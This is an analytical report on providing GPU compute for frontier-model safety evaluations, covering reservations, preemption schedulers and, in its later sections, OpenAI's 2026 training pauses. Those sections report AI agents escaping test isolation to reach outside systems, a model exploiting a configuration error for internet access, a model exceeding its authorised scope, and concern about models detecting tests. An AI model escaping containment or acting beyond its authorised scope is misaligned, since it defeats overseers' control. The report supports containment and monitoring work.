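
The illustrative evaluation of ten model versions needs about 300,000 GPU-hours, including a margin for failed runs. Running it in ten days (240 hours) takes 300,000 ÷ 240 = 1,250 GPUs. Suppose a developer runs four such evaluations a year and has 24,000 GPUs, of which 16,000 are pretraining a model and 8,000 run research experiments. The developer could provide the compute in three ways.

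A standing partition keeps 1,250 GPUs for evaluation all year. The four evaluations use them for 40 days, or 11% of the year, and they are idle for the other 325. This wastes 9.75 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 30 further evaluations of the same size. A smaller partition would waste less but take longer. Running all year, 137 GPUs could supply the same 1.2 million GPU-hours, but each evaluation would take three months.

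The developer could instead reserve 1,250 of the research GPUs for the ten days and let best-effort jobs use them until testing starts. If each job saves a checkpoint every half hour, it loses 15 minutes of work on average when it stops. With another ten minutes to restart, the loss is 25 minutes per GPU, or about 520 GPU-hours in all. This is less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours the evaluation uses.

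A loss of 25 minutes is plausible for a well-run training job. *PHOENIX* (2026), which presents a faster recovery system, cites Meta's checkpoint interval and restart time on about 100,000 GPUs, and these imply an average loss of about 27 minutes. But *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal stops in a pretraining project on 504 GPUs, with two to three hours lost in some unexpected failures. At 0.98 hours plus the restart, the reservation would waste about 1,400 GPU-hours, still under 0.5% of the evaluation's compute.

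The loss would also grow if a best-effort job spread beyond the reserved machines. If a synchronous job runs on 2,048 GPUs and only half of them are in the reservation, all 2,048 stop when the evaluation starts, and that job alone loses about 850 GPU-hours. The scheduler can avoid this by placing each best-effort job wholly inside or outside the reserved group.

Finally, the developer could pause the pretraining run and test on its 16,000 GPUs. If the tests split perfectly across the GPUs, they take at least 18.75 hours, plus the time to save and restart the run. If a single attempt takes 72 hours, the pause lasts at least that long. A 72-hour pause takes 1,152,000 GPU-hours from training, and the evaluation uses 26% of them. The run may also be slow at first after it resumes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs took a median of 34 minutes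 to return to 90% of its normal speed after a restart.

| | Standing partition | Reservation with best-effort jobs | Pause in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs used for evaluation | 1,250 | 1,250 | 16,000 |
| Length of each evaluation | 10 days | 10 days | 18.75 hours, or 72 with a long attempt |
| GPU-hours wasted per year | 9.75 million | About 2,100 | About 12,000, or 3.4 million with long attempts |
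| Delay to pretraining per year | None | None | At least 75 hours, or 12 days with long attempts |

The figures for wasted GPU-hours exclude the 1.2 million that the evaluations use. Those for the pause assume that saving and restarting the run takes 11 minutes and that the idle GPUs are not used for anything else.

The reservation wastes the least because it interrupts small jobs that can stop with little lost work. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that, with checkpoints every 30 minutes, one failure of the Llama 3 run would have meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average. That is about eight times the loss from the reservation.

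A pause delivers results sooner, which could matter if the developer already suspects the model is dangerous. For a routine test, a ten-day reservation during training would be cheaper. However, if further training must wait for the results, the reservation delays it by ten days, while a pause delays it by less than one day if the tests can be split.

### When the checkpoint is late

The calculation so far assumes that the model is ready on the day the reservation starts. If it is three days late and the 1,250 GPUs stand idle, the developer loses 90,000 GPU-hours, almost a third of the evaluation's compute.

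A slip of that size is realistic. The Beam run took 21.9 days and spent 77.0% of that time on productive training. During its final stretch, after engineers had made fixes, the share was 92.3%. If it had run at that rate throughout, it would have finished about three and a half days earlier, so a team that had booked testers based on the better rate would have kept them waiting that long.

A run can also end earlier or later than planned for reasons other than faults. Konishi and colleagues found that researchers often decide when to stop a run only after it has started, so a model may be ready before the evaluation team is.

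Running best-effort jobs until the checkpoint arrives can prevent most of the waste. The developer then loses about 520 GPU-hours to preemption, whether testing starts on day 1 or day 4. Because these jobs can stop at any time, the developer doesn't need to forecast the delay.

Lending the machines does not give the evaluation team its three days back. If the reservation still ends on day 10, only 210,000 GPU-hours remain. The team then has three options:

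- use about 1,790 GPUs for the remaining seven days
- extend the reservation to day 13
- cut the tests by 30%

An attempt that takes 72 hours has to start by the end of day 7, however many GPUs are available. That leaves only four days after the late checkpoint to prepare the attempt or repeat a failed one. According to SchedMD, Slurm cancels jobs by default when their reservation ends, although administrators can allow an overrun. Without that setting, an agent in the 70th hour of an attempt when the reservation ends would lose its remaining time.

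An extension works only if nobody else has booked the machines. The developer could therefore reserve 13 days from the start and give back whatever it doesn't need. JLSE's *Request a Reservation* describes such an arrangement at an Argonne computing testbed, where users who finish early can release their remaining time to others. If best-effort jobs ran on the machines during the spare days, the longer reservation would waste little computing time.

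### A date or a stage of training

The developer could also tie the window to the training run instead of the calendar. It might promise 1,250 GPUs for ten days, starting within 24 hours of the last pretraining checkpoint. A late checkpoint would then delay the window without shortening it.

Slurm's floating reservations could support this. An administrator can create a reservation whose start always stays a fixed time ahead, such as 24 hours. The scheduler then will not start any job on those nodes with a time limit of more than 24 hours, so they can always be empty within a day. SchedMD recommends this for maintenance. No job can run inside a floating reservation, so the administrator would have to replace it with an ordinary one when the checkpoint arrived. The drawback is that longer jobs could never use those nodes, even in months without an evaluation.

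A window with set dates suits outside testers and experts better, since they cannot keep a month free in case the model is ready. Automated tests can start at any hour, so a window tied to training progress is usually better for them.

If testing and release both have fixed dates, each day the checkpoint is late shortens the evaluation by a day. If the testing window instead opens at a set point in training, a late checkpoint delays the release, which gives the developer a commercial reason to finish on time or to shorten the tests. That point also needs a precise definition. If it is "90% of planned training", a developer that keeps changing the plan can postpone the evaluation indefinitely. A rule that staff cannot use the model internally until ten days of testing are complete would be harder to avoid.

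The developer can combine both approaches by giving testers an expected date, updating it every week as the run progresses, and guaranteeing a full ten days from when they receive the model. Fan and colleagues' results favour using CUA to reserve the machines, since collecting nodes as they come free handles an uncertain arrival better than preempting jobs for a predicted time.

### What turns a reservation into a guarantee

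The reserved machines will be free on time only if every job on them either has to end before the window starts or is one the scheduler is allowed to stop. How much notice the developer needs depends on which rule it relies on.

If job time limits are the only means of freeing machines, notice must be at least as long as the longest limit. Seven days would be enough at Meta's research clusters. By default, Slurm refuses to reserve nodes if a running job's limit extends past the reservation's start, so an evaluation team that asks only a day ahead may be unable to get the machines it needs. A pretraining run with no effective limit has to be on other machines.

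With preemption, the notice can be much shorter. Meta doesn't preempt a job during its first two hours, so about two hours' notice would be enough to clear the nodes. That notice has to include time for jobs to save their work. Fan and colleagues give malleable jobs two minutes' warning, as Amazon does for its spot machines, but assume that a rigid job needs ten minutes to save a checkpoint, or 20 if it uses 1,000 nodes or more. To allow for a 20-minute save, the scheduler has to begin at least 20 minutes before the window. It could instead stop the job after two minutes and free the machines on time, but the job would then have to resume from its last regular checkpoint.

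Fan and colleagues recommend that rigid jobs save more often than the usual formula for hardware failures suggests, because preemption interrupted jobs on their system more often than failures did. With only four evaluations a year, the extra saves would hardly be worthwhile. A best-effort job that is preempted every day would benefit more.

The guarantee must also last for the whole window. By default, Slurm replaces reserved nodes that break down, but only if suitable nodes are free, so a few spares are useful. No other job should be able to preempt the evaluation. If two evaluations overlap, there must be enough machines for both, or the later one may fail to start, as happened to 2% of the on-demand jobs in the simulation.

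Someone also has to approve the reservation. JLSE asks for five business days' notice and requires users to show why the normal queue is unsuitable, and even an approved request depends on machines being available. A developer that wants to guarantee compute for evaluation would settle approval and availability once, before the model exists, so that the evaluation team does not have to argue for a reservation in the week before release.

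### What research experiments still lose

Even a well-run reservation takes 300,000 GPU-hours from other work. The four evaluations use 1.7% of the 8,000 research GPUs' capacity over a year, but 15.6% during each ten-day window.

A busy cluster may be unable to absorb that. Kokolis and colleagues describe any downtime on Meta's clusters as a major event that leads to excessive queueing, and removing 15.6% of the GPUs for ten days has a similar effect. Suppose experiments normally keep 85% of the 8,000 GPUs busy, and the scheduler can keep at most 90% of available GPUs busy. The experiments need 6,800 GPUs, but during the evaluation they can use only about 6,075. After ten days, the backlog is 174,000 GPU-hours. Once the reserved machines return, the cluster can spare about 400 GPUs to work through the backlog, which takes another 18 days to clear.

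If the developer treats all experiments alike, an experiment that the next training run depends on might wait through much of those 28 days. The next run could then start late, even though the current run never stopped.

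## Lending reserved machines to other jobs: spare capacity in production clusters

The ten-day reservation wasted little in the worked example because best-effort jobs used the reserved GPUs until testing began. In a production cluster, the scheduler must keep deciding how many machines to lend. If it lends too many, it has to stop jobs constantly, and if it lends too few, machines are idle while jobs wait.

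Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba designed *GFS* for a cluster with both problems, which had 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. The eviction rate, meaning the share of best-effort runs that ended in preemption, averaged about 49.5% over four weeks. It peaked at 93.53% in the late morning and fell to 2.31% in quiet hours. Yet between 15% and 37% of the GPUs of each type had no job assigned. The researchers blame a fixed quota for best-effort jobs, which did not adjust as demand from priority jobs changed during the day.

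### Forecasting demand and setting the quota

GFS divides jobs into priority jobs and best-effort jobs. Priority jobs, which include language-model training and live customer services, can preempt best-effort jobs but cannot be preempted themselves.

The scheduler forecasts priority demand separately for each organisation that shares the cluster. It splits past GPU use into a slow trend and repeating cycles, then takes account of the hour, weekday, holidays and type of GPU. The forecast has a mean and a standard deviation for each coming period, so it shows how uncertain the demand is. GFS then works out the level that each organisation's demand should stay below with, say, 90% probability, takes the highest such level over the next few hours, and adds these peaks together. The quota is:

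**Best-effort GPUs = the smaller of (capacity − forecast peak) × safety factor and idle GPUs + GPUs already lent**

The GPUs already lent count only if their jobs have a guarantee for the whole forecast period.

Suppose two departments share 1,000 GPUs. In their busiest coming hour, one is expected to need 400 GPUs with a standard deviation of 30, and the other 300 with a standard deviation of 40. The 90% levels are 1.28 standard deviations above the means, or about 438 and 351. GFS reserves the sum, about 790 GPUs, and can lend the other 210. If only 120 are idle and 60 are already on loan, the quota is 120 + 60 = 180.

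Adding the separate peaks is cautious. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the chance that the departments together need more than 790 GPUs is about 4%, even if both are busiest at the same time.

The safety factor starts at one, and GFS updates the quota every five minutes. GFS lowers the factor when recent evictions are too frequent and raises it when evictions are rare but best-effort jobs have waited more than an hour.

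### Choosing which job to stop

When a priority job arrives, GFS looks for idle GPUs before it preempts anything. If there aren't enough, it lists the best-effort jobs on each node and calculates the GPU time each would lose if stopped, by multiplying its number of GPUs by the time since its last checkpoint. It spares the jobs that would lose the most, as long as stopping the others frees enough GPUs.

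For example, a priority job needs four GPUs on a node where two best-effort jobs hold four each. Stopping the job that saved a checkpoint 50 minutes ago would lose 200 GPU-minutes of work, so GFS stops the one that saved ten minutes ago, which loses 40. To choose between nodes, GFS considers both the GPU time that would be wasted and the number of jobs it would have to stop.

This rule can work against a safety evaluation in the best-effort class. If the evaluation saves every answer immediately, stopping it loses almost no work, so GFS would tend to stop it before a training job that saves less often.

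### What the forecasts achieved

The researchers compared GFS with four other schedulers by replaying jobs from April to June 2024 in a simulated cluster of 2,296 A100 GPUs. The table shows the results when they doubled the number of best-effort jobs.

| Scheduler | Method | Average wait, priority jobs | Average wait, best-effort jobs | Eviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YARN-CS | First come, first served, with preemption | 103 seconds | 85 minutes | 16.74% |
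| Chronus | Fixed leases of 5 or 20 minutes | 76 seconds | 20 minutes | Not reported |
| Lyra | Stops the jobs that are cheapest to preempt | 114 seconds | 84 minutes | 1.78% |
| FGD | Packs jobs to avoid unusable gaps | 112 seconds | 91 minutes | 15.36% |
| GFS | Forecasts and adjustable quota | 28 seconds | 10 minutes | 1.21% |

Averaged over three levels of best-effort demand, GFS had 33.0% fewer evictions and 44.1% shorter best-effort waits than the best alternative on each measure. The reduction in evictions is small in absolute terms because Lyra already kept the eviction rate below 2%.

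Forecasting mainly helped the best-effort jobs. When the researchers replaced the forecast with each organisation's peak from the previous week, the average best-effort wait rose from ten minutes to almost three hours, and the eviction rate rose to 8.08%. Stopping jobs at random raised the wait to 38 minutes and the eviction rate to 2.95%. Priority jobs waited about 28 seconds in every case.

The production results are harder to interpret. *GFS* compares January 2024, before deployment, with October 2024, after it. Eviction rates were below 10% for every type of GPU after deployment, and the rate on A100s had fallen by 67.81%. The share of GPUs assigned to jobs rose by between 6.94% and 22.79%, depending on the type, an increase the researchers value at about $459,715 a month. However, they also use October 2024 to illustrate the original problem, with an average eviction rate near 50%. The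 two descriptions cannot both be true of the same cluster in the same month. The comparison also has no control group, so other changes during those nine months could have contributed. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the method works.

### Evaluation as a priority job or a best-effort job

Putting safety evaluation in the priority class protects it from preemption once it has started, but doesn't guarantee it enough machines to start. More than half of the priority jobs in the simulation needed only one GPU, so their 28-second wait is little guide to how long an evaluation that needs 1,250 GPUs would wait. The evaluation could take idle GPUs and those running best-effort jobs, but not those running pretraining, which would also be in the priority class.

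GFS's forecast relies on daily and weekly patterns, so it would also miss a test that takes place four times a year. GFS would lend out the GPUs and then have to stop many jobs at once when the evaluation started. The developer can prevent this by using the advance notice described in the previous section to subtract the booked GPUs from the cluster's capacity before the window opens. In the two-department example, booking 150 GPUs would reduce the number available to lend from 210 to 60.

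GFS sets the best-effort quota to zero when it predicts that priority jobs will fill the cluster. An evaluation run as a best-effort job could therefore stall just before a release, when training and customer services may both need more machines. It could finish early in a quiet week, but nobody could promise outside testers a date.

When the researchers raised the guaranteed running time from one hour to four, the average wait for best-effort jobs rose from ten minutes to 52, because fewer GPUs were likely to stay free for that long.

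### Clearing the machines before the urgent job arrives

Priority does not help much if preemption is slow. *Best of Both Worlds* (Byun, Kepner and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem on supercomputers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where users expected large jobs to launch almost immediately. The operators wanted to run best-effort jobs in the background and let Slurm stop them whenever an urgent job arrived.

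In one test, researchers filled 64 nodes with a best-effort job and then submitted an urgent job that needed all 4,096 processor cores. On idle nodes, the fastest type of job they tested launched in about half a second. When the Slurm scheduler had to preempt the best-effort job automatically, launching took almost 1,000 times as long, or several minutes. Cancelling the best-effort job instead of returning it to the queue made no meaningful difference.

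Slurm was much faster when the operators separated the two steps, stopping the best-effort job before submitting the urgent one. The whole process then took about five seconds. They therefore wrote a script that runs every minute and keeps enough nodes idle for one user's largest permitted job. When an urgent job takes those nodes, the script stops the newest best-effort jobs to free another group. It also limits how many nodes best-effort jobs can use, so that they don't take the idle ones.

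With this script, most urgent jobs launched about as quickly as on an empty system. A second job that arrived within a minute might still have to wait for the script to run. The tests used ordinary processors and a version of Slurm that is at least six years old, so the exact delays may not apply to a current GPU cluster.

A launch delay of several minutes hardly matters in a ten-day evaluation window, unless testers submit thousands of short attempts as separate jobs and many of them trigger preemption. Clearing the machines once and then distributing the attempts among them would be better. Since the developer knows when the window opens, it could run a similar script shortly beforehand.

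### Machines that customers leave idle

Developers also use GPUs to answer customers' requests, which vary in volume during the day. Lyra, one of the schedulers in the GFS comparison, lends these GPUs to training jobs. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version from ByteDance and two universities in Hong Kong. In one ByteDance inference cluster, GPU use approached 95% at the evening peak but averaged about 65%, while training jobs in a separate cluster waited more than 50 minutes on average.

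The inference scheduler decides how many servers to lend and when to take them back, so customers keep priority. Aryl chooses which servers to return. It prefers to run malleable jobs on borrowed servers and shrinks them first. If it has to stop whole jobs, it tries to stop as few as possible. For instance, it would return two servers that share one job rather than two that run separate jobs, because only one job is interrupted.

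In a simulation using 15 days of job records, lending alone reduced the average wait for training from 51 minutes to 37 and raised combined use of the two clusters from 52% to 66%. The scheduler made 12.34 preemptions per 100 jobs submitted, compared with 20.89 when it chose servers at random. In a separate test on 64 GPUs, saving, moving and restarting a job took 63 seconds on average. That figure applies only to jobs with checkpoints. Jobs without them lose all their progress when preempted, and Li and colleagues note that such jobs were common at ByteDance.

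In 2025, DeepSeek said it similarly moves some nodes from inference to research and training at night, when fewer people use its models. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 nodes, and at most 278, over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, with eight H800 GPUs per node. The average is consistent with the daily cost of $87,072 in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), since 226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 per GPU-hour gives that amount.

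The difference between peak and average use is 51.25 nodes, or 410 GPUs. If all of it were available for evaluation, it would supply 9,840 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, the tests of one model version in the earlier example would take nearly three days, and the full evaluation of 300,000 GPU-hours would take about a month. Night-time capacity could therefore support regular testing of checkpoints, but not a full evaluation in a ten-day window before release. The counts cover a single day, so spare capacity on other days could be higher or lower.

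### How long the idle periods last

Idle capacity is less useful if customers keep interrupting the borrower. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They tracked 1,100 GPUs for a week and estimated that the company could lend about 38% of the GPU time. This is an upper bound, because it assumes unlimited demand from borrowers and ignores that large models need several GPUs at once. It also assumes that the customer's model can restart within seconds. If restarting took four minutes, the company could lend less than 8% of the GPU time.

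If the scheduler lent out each GPU after one minute without requests, customers would reclaim it about 99 times a day, and half of the resulting idle periods would last about a minute or less. Waiting 30 minutes would reduce this to 2.8 times a day, and 90% of the idle time would be in periods of at least an hour. However, the idle time available to lend would fall from 47.8% to 26.7% of GPU time, before allowing for limits on customers' delays.

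A developer could use short idle periods for questions that take seconds to answer and longer ones for agent tasks. Even the longer periods are uncertain, because the next customer could arrive at any time.

### Which evaluations can be interrupted

The work lost to an interruption depends on how long an attempt lasts and how much of its state testers can save. The table is based on the assumptions that the hourly risk of preemption is constant and that an interrupted attempt must restart from the beginning.

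| Length of attempt | Chance of finishing without interruption at 1% risk per hour | At 10% risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 90% | 35% |
| 72 hours | 48% | 0.05% |

At a 1% hourly risk of interruption, a 72-hour attempt would need about 106 hours of running time on average, including failed starts. At 10%, it would need more than two years. Short independent questions can therefore run on borrowed machines with little waste, but long agent runs need either protected machines or a way to resume after an interruption.

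Restarting can also distort the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts, and successful attempts take ten hours while unsuccessful ones take one. If each hour carries a 10% risk of interruption, a much larger share of the successes than of the failures will be lost. If testers discard the interrupted attempts, the measured success rate is about 9%. Replacing them with new attempts gives the same 9%, because attempts that would have succeeded are still more likely to be interrupted. Testers could then conclude that a model is below a safety threshold it has crossed.

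Testers can avoid this bias by pausing attempts and resuming them later. ModelLess can save a partly written answer and the model's cached calculations in main memory. In one four-hour test of each method on a single node, borrowers produced 22% more tokens with pausing than with restarting, and customers' median waiting time was almost the same. The gain would probably be larger for long agent runs, which lose more when they restart.

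An agent run also includes the environment in which the agent works, which the inference software doesn't save. The environment may include files, running programs and a simulated company network. If it shares a machine with the model, testers need a snapshot of both at the same point. If the snapshots are from different points, the model may resume with a record of commands that the restored environment never received.

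It is simpler to run the environment on separate machines that the scheduler doesn't reclaim. The model can then stop between steps while the environment's files and programs remain in place. Testers still have to keep connections from timing out and exclude the pause from the agent's time limit. The pause doesn't affect a token limit.

| Type of evaluation | What an interruption costs | Use of borrowed machines |
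|---|---|---|
| Short independent questions | One unfinished answer | Suitable |
| Many short attempts to measure harmful behaviour | One attempt | Suitable |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | Training since the last checkpoint | Suitable with frequent checkpoints |
| Long agent runs | Hours or days if the full state is not saved | Suitable only if they can resume correctly |
| Live red-teaming | Working time of human testers | Unsuitable |

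A developer can use different classes for different parts of an evaluation. Shi and colleagues let some jobs reserve a minimum number of copies of a model and use more when GPUs are free. The scheduler never preempts the reserved copies. An evaluation team could similarly reserve 600 GPUs for long agent runs and live testing, and run short questions on borrowed GPUs. If other jobs reclaimed the borrowed GPUs, the remaining tests would slow down but continue.

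### Chip type, memory and secret weights

A free GPU may be the wrong type for a job. ByteDance trained mainly on V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory and served customers on weaker T4 chips with 16. At most 21% of its training jobs could run on any type of GPU. Safety evaluation suits inference machines better than training does, because it mostly consists of running the model, and a developer usually intends to serve the finished model on such machines.

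T4 servers may still have too little memory. A server with eight T4s has 128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 810 gigabytes of weights, would need at least seven of them. The same weights would fit on one server with eight of the 141-gigabyte GPUs that Shi and colleagues describe. Compressing the weights could make a model fit on machines with less memory, but testers would then have to check that the compressed version behaves like the one the developer plans to release.

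Running evaluations on borrowed machines could also increase the risk of theft by copying a model's unreleased weights to many more servers. The placement rules in GFS and Aryl are based on job types, free GPUs and the disruption caused by preemption, not on whether a machine is secure enough for a secret model. An evaluation team would therefore have to borrow only machines that meet the same security requirements as the model's usual environment.

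ModelLess keeps the weights of inactive models in main memory so that the models can resume within seconds. With an unreleased model, this could leave a copy of the weights on a machine after another job has taken over its GPUs. The developer could erase the copy at every handover, but would then lose much of the speed that makes short loans worthwhile.

Security also limits who can borrow machines from the evaluation team. Suppose the developer keeps 1,250 GPUs in a secure area, and jobs with permission to run there can use only 400 of them between evaluations. The other 850 would be idle for 325 days a year, wasting about 6.6 million GPU-hours. Even with lending, that is two-thirds of the waste from the standing partition in the previous section. Moving more ordinary research into the secure area would reduce the waste, but each additional user and program would need security checks.

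## OpenAI in 2026: safety checks that stopped training

Security limits where an evaluation can run, and in 2026 it also prevented OpenAI from training at times. Between July and October, the company stopped or held back work on its most capable models several times.

| When | What stopped | What OpenAI was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New evaluations, better alignment and monitoring |
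| After the July incident | Frontier models that could run code or use internet tools in research clusters | Containment, and a decision on each workload |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Containment and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Results of smaller training runs and evaluations |
| From August | Many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra | More secure environments |
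| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and other work in which the most capable models use tools | Security tests, repairs, monitoring and a reliable shutdown |
| From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that met the safety standards |

### July and August

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest stop, which affected internal use of a model. The model had been through the existing evaluations but failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Running the old tests on more GPUs would not have caught the failures, because the tests did not cover them.

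An incident that began in a safety evaluation led to most of the later changes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (2026) reports that agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and reached Hugging Face's systems. An evaluation window therefore needs containment and monitoring as much as a training run does. OpenAI immediately stopped the riskiest kinds of model use in its research clusters, restored a more limited way to run code, and then decided workload by workload what could resume.

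On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that company policy required a pause in development at that level. However, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Under that wording, development has to stop only if the safeguards are not ready.

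They were not all ready. During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August.

OpenAI held its largest planned RL run pending the smaller training runs and evaluations, the clearest case in 2026 of training waiting for evaluation results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the hold ended on 28 August.

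### September and October

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* (2026), the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

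OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

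OpenAI itself decided the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

The company also began training its frontier models without live internet access, using stored web pages and simulated sites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the practical difficulties. An OpenAI security engineer said that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off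 from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. This setup also complicates safety evaluations, because a model may behave differently with stored pages than with the live web it will use after release.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, not a training run. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The tests had already found this fault, and OpenAI needed a model that could pass them. More compute for testing might have revealed the fault sooner but would not have corrected it.

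### Was evaluation compute scarce?

In its August post, OpenAI mentions substantial engineering work, new security requirements and the need for more evidence, but does not give a shortage of evaluation compute as a reason for any delay. Press accounts of the September stop mention tests and repairs, but not a shortage of GPUs.

This is only weak evidence that evaluation teams had enough machines. Companies rarely publish their compute queues, and stopping a large RL run frees many GPUs, so a shortage is unlikely to show up during a pause. A shortage could still have existed before July, when more compute might have let OpenAI test more thoroughly.

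The new safeguards increase the compute an evaluation needs. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. If monitoring adds 20% to the illustrative 300,000 GPU-hours, the total becomes 360,000. The developer then needs either 1,500 GPUs for 10 days or the original 1,250 GPUs for 12 days.

Reserving compute would have helped little in late September, because OpenAI stopped evaluation along with training. A ten-day window that opened on 20 September would have closed before the work resumed. Best-effort jobs with less capable models could have used the machines, but the evaluation team would have needed a new date. A developer can avoid losing reserved time this way by promising ten days on which testing is permitted, rather than ten calendar days.

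### Safety cases and stage reviews

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI proposed making some of these checks permanent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to the question of whether training may continue. For example, a developer might argue that a run is safe because the model cannot reach the internet, and support this with the results of attempted escapes. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or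 nuclear power.

Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists reviewers including a head or vice-president of research, the head of security and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If three reviewers need two days each, they add two days to the schedule when they work at the same time and six when they work one after another.

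Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). Otherwise, a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test could pass the review.

OpenAI soon applied part of this widely. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that by November every research workload in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. In September, the company had called full safety cases an aspiration, so the documents it approves for everyday jobs are probably much simpler. Evaluations count as workloads, so testers may need approval as well as machines. If approval takes a day, a developer that has reserved 1,250 GPUs loses 30,000 GPU-hours unless other jobs can use them.

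According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal deployment, and another to advance to external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards. Research relies more on containment and monitoring, because evidence of the model's alignment is still limited. Later stages rely more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system, because the model has wider access. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

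### How a review puts evaluation on the critical path

A project's critical path is its longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, so a delay to any of them delays the whole project. Evaluation is on the critical path only if training has to wait for an approved result.

Suppose an RL run uses 16,000 GPUs and takes 40 days. On day 20, the developer sends a checkpoint for ten days of tests on other machines, followed by a two-day review. The developer can pause the run until the decision on day 32 or let it continue. If the checkpoint fails, the developer goes back to it and corrects the problem.

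| | Checkpoint passes | Checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training waits | Run ends on day 52 | Correction starts on day 32 |
| Training continues | Run ends on day 40 | Correction starts on day 32, and 4.6 million GPU-hours of training are discarded |

Continuing to train saves 12 days if the model passes and loses no calendar time if it fails, though a failure means discarding about $11.5 million of training at the $2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier. If no other job can use the 16,000 GPUs, waiting wastes the same amount whether the model passes or fails. The main reason to wait is therefore the risk of something going wrong during those 12 days.

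If training has to wait for safety tests, more evaluation compute can shorten the delay. If the tests use the stopped run's own GPUs and the longest attempt lasts 72 hours, testing takes three days and the review takes two. Training is then delayed by five days instead of 12, plus the time to save and restart the run. Only shorter attempts or a faster review would reduce the delay further.

The finished model needs its own tests whichever option the developer chooses. If these tests also take 12 days, the earliest release is on day 52 if training continues and day 64 if it pauses.

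### When training can continue during the tests

Continuing training is easiest to justify if the danger would arise only from later use. For example, a test might measure whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. As long as nobody outside the test can use the model, a few more days of training do not give anyone that help. The extra training does make the weights more valuable to a thief, so the developer still needs good security.

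The argument for continuing to train during safety testing is much weaker if the model might cause harm while it trains. A model takes no actions in ordinary pretraining, but in RL it may run code, use tools and look for unintended ways to earn a high score. In its August post, OpenAI listed frontier RL runs among the workloads it considered most dangerous, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The September incident happened during such a run. If testers are still trying to find out whether a model will break out of its environment, developers who keep training it there are assuming that it won't.

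A developer that continues training before the safety result arrives must also be able to undo the extra training. Restoring the old checkpoint is simple, but the newer model may already have written training data or graded other models' answers. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track every downstream use of a model so that they can remove the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. It would be safer not to use the newer checkpoints for anything else until the result arrives.

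Test results also go out of date while training continues. In the example, the model on day 32 has had 60% more training than the checkpoint tested on day 20. A narrow pass on day 20 is weak evidence that the current model would pass, so the developer should stop training before results reach the danger threshold. It could also run short tests more often, although these may miss capabilities that only appear with large budgets.

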